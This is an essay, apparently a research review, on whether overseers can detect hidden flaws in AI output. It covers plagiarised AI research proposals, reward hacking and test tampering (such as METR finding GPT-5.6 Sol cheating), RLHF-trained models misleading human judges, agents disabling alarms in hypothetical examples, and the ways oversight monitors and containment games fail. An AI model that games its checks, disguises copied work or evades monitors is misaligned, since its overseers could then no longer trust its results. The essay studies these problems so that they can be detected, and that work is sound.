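Christiano called his plagiarism example simple and contrived. A reader could accept every step of the argument and still think it unimportant. Few people would regard an unoriginal essay as a disaster, and nobody needs an AI system to produce strings that didn't come from an oracle, so the example alone doesn't seem to justify years of safety research.

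A commenter later told Christiano that he had never really understood the motivation for the problem, because he didn't see why it was important for an AI to create original art. He asked for an example with higher stakes. Christiano referred him to a newer post about an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The user wants to be safe and gives the agent a high reward when no attack appears to have taken place. The agent searches for actions that will lead the user to conclude this. It can keep attackers out, or it can disable the mechanisms that would have revealed an attack.

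Seeing every bit that crosses the network wouldn't be enough for the overseer to tell these apart, because harmless and harmful traffic can look the same to someone who doesn't understand what they do. Here too, one successful break-in proves that the system wasn't secure, but there is no comparably short proof that a system is secure.

The commenter wasn't satisfied, because he had assumed that the overseer would follow the rule for approval-directed agents and reward an action only if she could foresee good results from it. She would then rate a change in the alarm system low if she didn't understand it. Christiano answered that an overseer who rejects every action whose success she can't explain will have a less useful agent than a competitor who doesn't.

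The commenter then asked why the overseer couldn't approve such an action because it had worked before. This is probably his strongest point, since people rely on medicines and machines because they have worked in the past. Christiano replied that this brings the original problem back. If the overseer concludes that an action worked because it appeared to, the agent may know why it actually failed. For example, a disabled alarm reports no attacks even when they happen. To get the full benefit of the agent, the overseer needs to rely on past results, which is safe only if she can tell real successes from apparent ones.

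Even an agent less capable than its overseer could know things about network traffic that she doesn't. Christiano's explanation was that training adjusts the agent over a great many examples, from which it can pick up regularities that nobody has stated. The overseer can study the same examples, but she may not learn everything from them that the agent did.

The one-third calculation supports his view that the low stakes of plagiarism are no defence. It used only the score of an undetected copy, the score of honest work and the chance of detection, so the result would be the same whether the copy's true value was slightly below that of honest work or catastrophically low. An agent trained on scores has as much reason to disable an alarm as to copy an essay if the scores and the chances of detection are the same. An overseer who knows that the stakes are high will presumably look harder, which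 may raise the chance of detection above the threshold, but only for features that a harder look would reveal.

The objection does have force against a broader claim about how often oversight fails. jessicat, Christiano, and Taylor and colleagues chose or constructed cases in which checking is unusually difficult, so their examples show that a more capable overseer can fail but don't show how often she will. Much valuable work leaves better evidence. A bridge design comes with calculations that another engineer can repeat, and a mathematical proof can be checked line by line. For work like this, an overseer can demand the evidence and withhold the reward until she has it. The plagiarism argument applies to the parts of a task where good work can't be proved good, and the size of those parts varies from job to job.

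## Has copied work by real AI systems been taken for new work?

The plagiarising agents discussed in 2016 were hypothetical. By 2024, researchers were asking language models, which learn to produce text by training on vast amounts of it, to propose new research. That year, Si and colleagues gave specialists a shuffled mix of proposals by people and by a model, and the specialists rated the model's as more novel.

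Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 specialists in language processing to assume that the model had plagiarised and to look for its sources. The specialists examined 50 documents. Thirty-six were proposals that Gupta and Pruthi had generated themselves, using Si's software and Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four were proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. The other ten were written by The AI Scientist, a system that produces whole research papers, and had been showcased by its makers.

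A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point for point, and 4 if a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi emailed the researchers who wrote the earlier papers about every document with a 4 or 5, and adjusted the scores according to their replies.

Twelve of the 50 documents, or 24%, had a score of 4 or 5 that the source authors confirmed. Including accusations that went unconfirmed because the source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Gupta and Pruthi think the true share is probably above 24%, since a thorough search takes more time than their specialists had. But people told to find plagiarism may see it where there is none, and some of the specialists did. The source authors reviewed 18 documents and lowered the scores of six to a 2 or 3. The 24% already accounts for those corrections,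 so it is the safer figure, though it comes from a small sample in a single field.

Five of the twelve were among the fourteen documents the systems' makers had chosen to display. One, from Si and colleagues, proposed a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It followed a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step but renamed the terms, calling a "weighted adjacency matrix" a "resonance graph", for example. Lin and colleagues agreed that it was plagiarism. The reviewers in Si's study had missed the copying, probably because they were assessing novelty and feasibility rather than searching for a source. Like MIRI's judge of the copied novel, they had only the new text.

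Si's software includes a plagiarism check. A language model writes queries for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and collects up to 100 results. It then compares the proposal with the ten most relevant papers and discards it if one of them is substantially similar. This removes only about 1% of proposals. The specialists found seven confirmed cases of copying (19%) among the 36 new proposals, all of which had passed the check. If those 36 were typical, the check caught at most about one copied proposal in twenty, even if everything it removed was a copy. In the earlier calculation, copying stopped benefiting the agent only when the overseer caught a third of copies.

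To see where such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had OpenAI's GPT-4o turn 480 published papers into disguised proposals. When they gave a model both the proposal and its source, it recognised the copying 89% of the time. When the model first had to find the source through Semantic Scholar, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded in 51% of cases and GPT-4o in 69%. They also tried 36 of the proposals on OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers by meaning and keyword, and on Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector. Neither caught any. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the source, as Taylor and colleagues had supposed. The test was easier than real cases, because each proposal copied a single paper on purpose.

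Gupta and Pruthi write that the rewording in the "resonance graph" proposal "may be interpreted as adversarial behavior", meaning that the model has learned to disguise existing work. The rewording could also come from the software's prompt for novel ideas, since a model trying to comply could easily put new names on old methods. The software only prompts the model and doesn't train it on whether anyone catches its copies. The experiment therefore shows that judges miss borrowed work, but not that training on their scores makes copying more common, which is the next step in Christiano's argument.

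It is also unclear how much the models knew about their sources. A model that reproduces a known method might be unable to say that it is known, and would then have nothing to withhold from the overseer. When Gupta and Pruthi asked models to identify the sources of the disguised proposals from memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded for 1% and GPT-4o for 33%, although GPT-4o had written the proposals. By Taylor and colleagues' standard for having beliefs, these models mostly didn't know the sources. This evidence is indirect, however, because Gupta and Pruthi didn't ask any model to identify the sources of proposals it had written without instructions to copy.

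### The Erdős problems

Even in mathematics, where a trained reader can check a proof line by line, a correct proof may not be new. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems across more than 1,000 papers and many letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects them and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke posted about results that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had produced for ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. GPT-5 had instead found published papers that already solved them. Bloom, whose site lists the problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder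 reported that "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil later deleted his post.

According to Bloom's correction, GPT-5 produced references to existing solutions. The claim of novelty came from Weil, who took a label on a website as evidence that nobody had solved the problems. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote instead that the model had taken answers from the internet and passed them off as its own. The episode is a poor example of a hidden feature, because anyone who opened the references could have seen that the solutions were old.

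A case two months later is closer to the 2016 example. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price had been giving batches of Erdős problems to a newer model, GPT-5.2. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 on Christmas morning. He believed this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had settled by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of the kind, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

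Checking the proof's logic would not have helped Barreto, whose mistake was about its novelty. GPT-5.2 may have absorbed the 1977 result in training, or it may have worked out an answer without it. In the second case, the model had no information about the source to withhold. Barreto would still have been wrong about the novelty, but so would an overseer who knew everything the model knew.

Claims of new solutions now tend to go through two checks, one for whether the proof is valid and one for whether it had already been found. In January 2026, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728. Aristotle, a program from the start-up Harmonic, certified that the proof was logically sound, and nobody could find an earlier proof. The search is less conclusive than the certification, because the people searching may have missed an earlier proof.

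That same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported using its Gemini model to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. Of the thirteen it could close, nine already had forgotten solutions in the literature, and it solved the other four. For a little-known problem, the label "open" is therefore weak evidence that a model's proof is new.

Copied work is probably much less likely to be taken for new work when the problem is famous. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points in the plane can be the same distance apart. Nine mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper. Most mathematicians had believed the conjecture, so an earlier disproof would have surprised the whole field and could hardly have gone unnoticed the way an answer to a minor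 question in a 1977 paper did.

### A disputed enzyme system

In September 2026, a dispute began over earlier work that, unlike the work in the Erdős cases, had not been published. On 23 September, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), saying that its model Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted into a tool for editing genes.

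*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) describes a search in which Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look through public DNA databases for interesting and undescribed reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents running on Claude examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours, selected about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats near the gene for one enzyme. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

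Anthropic's scientists then tested the system in a laboratory and found that the repeats produce a series of short RNAs. The company published a preprint, which had not been peer reviewed, and said it didn't know what the system does. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed novelty only for the surrounding arrangement, which includes the repeats and an additional protein of unknown function.

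Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described the same thing. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to the Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, that he had put drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the system into his private Claude account. He called Anthropic's result "essentially the same finding".

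Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. He suggests that information about his research may have reached Claude through its training, but he finds it more plausible that people with considerable relevant knowledge guided the search more closely than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that the preprint's lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR, and that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. This fits the explanation Mestre favors but doesn't establish it, since experts can also give a broad instruction and leave the rest to the agents.

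Finkelstein also noted that separate research groups often arrive at the same result. Coincidence is more plausible here than it would be for two matching novels, because both groups were studying something that exists in nature, and Claude's agents were searching public databases. The public evidence doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

Whichever is right, the people who judged the result to be new could not have found Mestre's work through a literature search. His research became known because he recognised it in the announcement. An overseer in Christiano's library could in principle read every book, but here the possible source was a private document, and the only people certain to know its contents were its owner and those he had shown it to.

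Earlier that month, OpenAI had faced a similar complaint when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, had also been developing a solution and had entered all their drafts into OpenAI's tool Codex. According to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. He says he learned that the model hadn't looked up user data, but got no answer about training.

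OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But according to The Indian Express' *Navier-Stokes problem*, the company could not rule out that data from researchers' use of its products, with personal details removed, had helped to improve its models. This suggests that even a model's developer may be unable to say which texts contributed to a result, though it is far from an admission that the model used Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas.

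### Tracing an output to its sources

A judge could detect plagiarism much better if she knew which texts the agent had drawn on. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that searches for those texts in a language model's training text, which contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

The tool relies on a suffix array, a list of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to one another in the list, and a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the range left to search. A list of a trillion positions takes about 40 halvings. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an output that occur word for word in the training text. It then ranks the documents containing them with BM25, a standard search formula that favours documents sharing many words, especially rare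 words, with the output.

Changing the words can defeat this method. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed identifiers, the names that programmers choose for variables and functions. Renaming doesn't change what the code does, but each new name interrupts a stretch that would otherwise match the source. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed identifier. In longer snippets, only short fragments still matched, and many unrelated documents contained the same fragments.

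The paper measures the damage by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the true source always comes first in the results and 50% if it always comes second. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below another method in the same test. These experiments were preliminary and concerned code. But prose can be reworded in more ways than code, and the "resonance graph" proposal had new names and a new structure throughout, so word matching would probably have found only stock phrases in it.

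An overseer could search by meaning, but OpenScholar does that and still missed every disguised proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's test. An overseer could also ask the model to name its sources. When Gupta and Pruthi tried this in a few cases, the models mostly cited a handful of well-known papers. The models they tested date from 2024, and GPT-5's results on the Erdős problems show that later models can find obscure but directly relevant papers. However, finding a relevant paper is a different task from reporting which texts shaped an answer, and a model may have no record of which texts did.

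Even a perfect word-for-word match shows only that a passage was in the training text, not that the model relied on it, since two writers can produce the same short phrase independently. The search also requires access to the training text, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. Anthropic could search the text it used to train Claude for Mestre's drafts, and a long match would show that they were included. If the search found nothing, Mestre could still reasonably ask whether the text included a paraphrase of his work.

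## How much does an overseer lose as the agent grows more capable than it?

The judges who missed copied work in Gupta and Pruthi's study mostly lacked information. Missing information is also the main concern in the 2016 texts, which assume an overseer more capable than the agent. Most later experiments use an overseer weaker than the agent. In many of them the overseer lacks both information and ability, so it is hard to tell how much each one weakens oversight.

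### Ratings from four games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had up to 14 language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an agent. Nearly every model played both roles against the others. From the results, Engels and colleagues worked out two Elo ratings for each model in each game, one as overseer and one as agent. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between two of them gives a chance of winning. If *d* is the agent's rating minus the overseer's, the overseer's chance is

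1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

If the overseer's rating is 1,000 and the agent's is 1,200, then *d* is 200, *d*/400 is 0.5, and 10^0.5 is about 3.16. The overseer's chance is 1/(1 + 3.16), or 24%. It would be 50% if their ratings were equal, and 1/11, or 9%, if the agent were 400 points ahead.

These ratings measure skill at one game. Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. They expected a model's game rating to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once further ability made no difference. The slope of the line is the number of game points a model gains for each point of general ability.

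How much an overseer loses depends on the agent's slope. If the two start level and the agent gains 200 general points while the overseer stays the same, a slope of 1 raises the agent's game rating by 200 and lowers the overseer's chance of winning from 50% to 24%. With a slope of 0.25, the chance drops only to 43%, and with a slope of zero it stays at 50%. The agent's slope varied widely across the four games.

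| Game | What the overseer does and sees | Agent's rating as its general ability rises | Overseer's rating as its general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five overseers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Rises | Rises faster |
| Debate | Reads two agents' arguments for opposite answers and picks a side, without seeing any source article | Flat | Rises |
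| Backdoor Code | Reads a program, with comments removed, and decides whether the agent has hidden a fault in it | Rises steeply | Nearly flat |
| Wargames | Tries to contain an AI in a fictional company, and sees only a narrator's updates from its own side | Mostly flat | Rises |

In Debate and Wargames, a given overseer lost little or nothing when the agent became more capable. In Debate, this is partly because the design gives a more persuasive agent a more persuasive opponent. In Wargames, models of different ability used similar strategies, which may be why the more capable ones escaped no more often.

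In Backdoor Code, where the results look the most worrying, overseers were about as likely to catch a working fault from a strong agent as from a weak one. Stronger agents won more often because they more often produced a fault that worked, and the rules counted a failed attempt as a win for the overseer. Also, in the procedure that Engels and colleagues describe, the overseer reviews only programs that contain a fault, so an overseer that called every program suspicious would have done very well.

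Engels and colleagues' best-known figures are estimated success rates for a gap of 400 general points: 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. They calculated these rates for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. They did not measure them in games between models 400 points apart, and the strongest and weakest models in the study differ by only 274 points. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so the chances multiply, and two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give a 49% chance overall. For each game, they chose the number of steps that gave the highest success rate.

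The 51.7% figure for Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

Within each game, every overseer gets the same kind of information, so the overseers' slopes isolate the effect of ability, but the success rates also reflect what the overseer can't see, such as who the Mafia player is. The agents misbehaved because they were prompted to, so the games measure how well overseers detect misbehavior, not what training on the overseers' scores would produce.

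*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar comparison on records of agents' behaviour, half of them deceptive. Four versions of one model, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, served as both judges and agents, in all 16 combinations. Judges became less accurate as the agent grew, and small judges did worse than large ones. Letting the judge reason at length before answering didn't consistently help. But with formal verification, which tests precise claims by logic, even the smallest judge did well against the largest agent. This suggests that the records held evidence that the unaided judges failed to use.

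### Judges who see the whole answer

The clearest way to isolate the effect of ability is to hide nothing from the overseer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) showed a judge a problem and another model's complete answer, then asked whether the answer was correct. The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and a computer could check the answers to both.

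The experiments covered five pairs of models. In the three programming pairs, the judge's solve rate was about 9 to 13 percentage points lower than that of the model it judged. The gap was much wider in the two logic pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%.

When the answering model also argued for its answer, judges tended to agree with it more, whether it was right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues then added a critic, which read the same problem and answer and was free to agree or disagree. In both logic pairs and one programming pair, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 14 to 16 points on a scale that weights correct and incorrect answers equally, though with a simpler prompt the gain in the programming pair was only 7 points. The critic pointed to something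 specific, such as an input on which the program fails, that the judge could check even if it couldn't have found it. It did not give the judge access to hidden facts.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges in those pairs also did less of their own checking when they had a critic's opinion. In one pair, the share of correct verdicts based on the judge's own checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

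The gap in solving ability therefore doesn't predict how much help a judge can use. Gemini 3 Flash was by far the weakest judge relative to the model it judged, yet it gained as much as the others. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis because five pairs can't establish a rule, and they don't know whether it applies to work that a computer can't grade.

Their experiment also helps explain why earlier studies of debate disagreed. Many of those studies asked a judge about a passage that only the debaters could read. Debate helped in that setting, but its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Elasky and colleagues take this as a sign that part of the benefit came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

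### Monitors that lack the decisive fact

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) isolates the opposite cause. In its setup, an AI assistant serves many customers and sometimes gives one customer's details to another. A monitor reads a single exchange and has to approve or block it. Xu measures the monitor's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of leaks it blocks and the share of clean exchanges it approves.

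There is an upper limit on this accuracy for any monitor, however capable:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much leaks differ from clean exchanges. It is 1 if the two never overlap and 0 if they have the same distribution, in which case no monitor can do better than guessing. If it is 0.5, no monitor can do better than 75% accuracy.

Xu produced exchanges with a TV of 0 by picking two equally plausible values for a field, such as two delivery addresses, and tossing a coin to decide which was the customer's own. Nine language models scored about 50%, as any monitor must. Xu then made the leaks visible by using values of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address. A 20-line program caught all of these, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Xu detected no advantage for the more capable models, though the sample was only nine.

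The models did badly on the visible leaks even though the exchange contained everything they needed. When Xu told them to check whether the value was the right kind for the field, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. They could make this check but didn't until told to.

Xu mathematically divides a monitor's shortfall into three parts. Suppose a perfect monitor could score 90% at telling leaks from clean exchanges, the best possible monitor with this one's background knowledge could score 80%, and this one scores 65%. Of the 35 points it loses, 10 are unavoidable because leaks and clean exchanges don't differ enough, 10 come from missing knowledge, and 15 come from failing to use the knowledge it has. The encrypted cat pictures of 2016 are a case of missing knowledge, because only someone with the key could tell them from innocent ones.

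No instruction helped the models detect leaks that looked like clean exchanges. They needed a second run of the same request, with the other customers' data changed, to see whether the reply changed too. Asking them to imagine this run left their accuracy at 50.4%, while giving them an actual second run and a rule for comparing the two raised it to 90.0%. In a related test, giving the models the customer's true details but no rule for comparing them raised accuracy only to 68.2%. The most capable models Xu tested were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer ones may well notice more of the visible leaks, but they can't do better than 50% from a single exchange on leaks that look like clean exchanges.

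More information can also make a judge worse. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested judges on 120 recorded tasks, with and without the policy document the agent was supposed to follow. The strongest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, became too strict when it had the document, and its score fell from about 0.74 to 0.58. The size of the drop is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.27.

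### People as judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges. The researchers used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train small language models to answer questions about a story and to write programs. In this method, a second model usually learns to predict human ratings, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training.

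For the reading task, 35 people each had three minutes per answer. They saw the story, the question, two possible answers, and the agent's choice with its argument. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. A program's reward in training depended on whether it passed two simple tests, which Wen and colleagues used to imitate how the students checked programs.

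| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, score learned from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, score learned for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

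After training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. They spent as long on the trained agent's outputs as on the earlier ones, or slightly longer, so they hadn't become lazier.

The agent in this study wasn't more capable than its judges, though people often cite the study as evidence about overseeing systems more capable than ourselves. On the reading task, the agent chose the right answer about half the time, as it would by guessing. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people well over ten minutes to read, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit. The evaluators had access to the information but not enough time to read it all, so the experiment doesn't isolate either cause.

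Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later questioned the training itself. They examined the code and found that the reward model had never seen the stories, so it scored each argument without being able to tell whether it was true. The agent saw only a shortened story, and in about 86–88% of cases the missing part was needed to determine the answer. An agent trained this way can learn to sound convincing, but it can't learn to answer correctly more often.

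Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two reading settings with the full stories and a newer model. The agent's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but removed the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. The stories therefore account for most of the improvement. But both the agent and the model that scored it got the full stories, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from better-informed scores.

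Wen and colleagues defended withholding the story from the scoring model in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They did it to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, and they said that shortened inputs are common in practice. Their critics accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows how often ordinary training does so. The critics didn't repeat the human study and left the programming result largely untested, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also lost text. The error rates in the table are probably best read as what can happen when a badly informed overseer assigns the scores.

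*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of ability in people. The participants were high-school graduates, who were shown mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They saw each problem in full, along with an AI system's full answer, which was wrong half the time. Few of them could have solved the problems themselves.

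Participants who saw only the answer judged it correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. An explanation arguing for the answer raised this to 58.3%, mainly because people accepted more answers overall, including 75% of the right ones (up from 61%) and about 58% of the wrong ones (up from 53%). Participants who read arguments for and against the answer reached 60.4% and accepted only about 47% of the wrong answers. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so differences of five or six points could be due to chance. The evidence is clearer that none of the explanations made these participants reliable judges.

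Other studies also find that people accept AI answers too readily. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), students judged AI answers to questions about digital circuits. On seven questions for which no model matched the official solution, they judged a wrong answer correct 68% of the time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people found AI advisers more persuasive and more reliable than human ones. A record of helpful advice made the AI advisers more persuasive, but not the human ones. Seeing an agent do well may therefore make an overseer more likely to believe it when it is wrong.

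### A result that doesn't show how the agent got it

Missing information caused problems outside the laboratory in a recent attempt to measure a model's ability. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

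METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model obtained hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

- Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
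- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

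All three depend on METR finding the cheating. An automatic test shows only whether the output passed, so a pass obtained by cheating looks the same as an honest one. How the model got the result is a hidden feature of the output, and even a far more capable judge couldn't recover it from a list of passes and failures. METR needed evidence of what the model had done, and OpenAI gave it access to the model's reasoning. If METR missed some cheating, those passes counted as successes, and the 11.3-hour estimate is too high even by its own counting rule.

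METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was open enough to detect. It would be more worried by a future model that appeared to cheat much less, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, and that ruling it out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

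## Can the agent be rewarded for revealing what the overseer cannot see?

METR needed evidence of how GPT-5.6 Sol got its results, because the results alone didn't show it. Christiano suggested in 2016 that an overseer could get such evidence from the agent itself. Along with its output, the agent would produce a report to help the overseer judge that output. Taylor and colleagues apply the idea to the copied novel, where the report could list the works that the story refers to or copies from. They want the report to be as informative as possible, even when it lowers the novel's score.

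Asking for a report isn't enough. An agent that earns only the score will learn to leave out any source that would lower it, so the overseer has to reward the report as well. The obvious way is to add a second term to the agent's reward:

reward = score + λ × informativeness.

Informativeness is how much the overseer learns about the output from the report, measured here from 0 to 1. The overseer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the report counts.

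Suppose, as before, that original work scores 0.6, and that a copy scores 0.9 if the overseer thinks it is original and 0 if she knows it is a copy. For simplicity, suppose also that she never discovers a copy without the agent's help. Original work has no sources to disclose, so its report earns nothing.

| What the agent submits | Score | Informativeness | Reward | If λ = 0.5 | If λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
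| A copy, with its source hidden | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A copy, with its source disclosed | 0 | 1 | λ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Original work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The hidden copy earns the most if λ is below 0.9, and the disclosed copy earns the most if it is above 0.9. Original work never earns the most, because the hidden copy always earns 0.3 more. Saunders describes the same dilemma without numbers in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, a short post from May 2017. When a good explanation would lower the score, the agent tends either to do things it can explain well but that aren't good, or to do things that seem good and withhold the explanation.

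Original work earns nothing for reporting "I copied nothing", even though the statement is informative if true, because a copier can say the same thing. If the overseer paid the full λ for it, original work would earn 0.6 + λ and the hidden copy would earn 0.9 + λ, so the hidden copy would still earn 0.3 more.

Taylor and colleagues also ask what form the report should take. A list of sources can expose copying but not a message hidden in a cat picture. They imagine a system that can also commit "some third offence that we did not consider", and say it isn't clear what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal all three. A form with fixed fields covers only the offences its designer thought of. Free text can describe anything, but the overseer then has to judge how informative it is about a fault she hasn't thought of.

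### Getting the information without the agent's cooperation

Christiano also considered letting the overseer read the agent's computation. The information she lacks comes from that computation, so in principle she could find it there even if the agent had no reason to disclose it. But she might not understand it, since nobody designs learned systems to be understandable and their internal states are long lists of numbers.

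Researchers can now train one program to interpret another's internal states. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a small coding model, Qwen3-8B, that could pass its tests either by repairing its program or by tampering with the tests. They trained simple classifiers to recognise attempts to cheat from the model's internal states as it wrote. Their best monitor combined these classifiers with simple features of the finished files. Given a dishonest and an honest attempt at the same problem, it rated the dishonest one more suspicious 99.7% of the time, on average.

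Jiang and colleagues then used a monitor of the model's internal states to penalise cheating during training. The share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the model could still produce honest, correct solutions. The monitor also remained accurate as the model changed. This is encouraging because earlier studies they cite had found that training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it.

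However, the classifiers had to learn from examples labelled honest or dishonest. Another model, GPT-5.4, supplied most of these labels by inspecting the finished files and the test results. A careful overseer could therefore have seen the cheating in the output, and the monitor made it possible to detect it quickly, using few resources. But nobody could label a novel as copied without finding its source. A monitor trained on known copies might recognise unknown ones if copying always looks similar inside the model, but this experiment doesn't test that.

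Christiano also suggested training a second system to explain the agent's outputs. This explainer would be rewarded only for informative explanations, so it would lose no reward by exposing a copy. But it would first have to identify the copy, and a separate system that sees only the novel would have to search the library, just as the overseer would.

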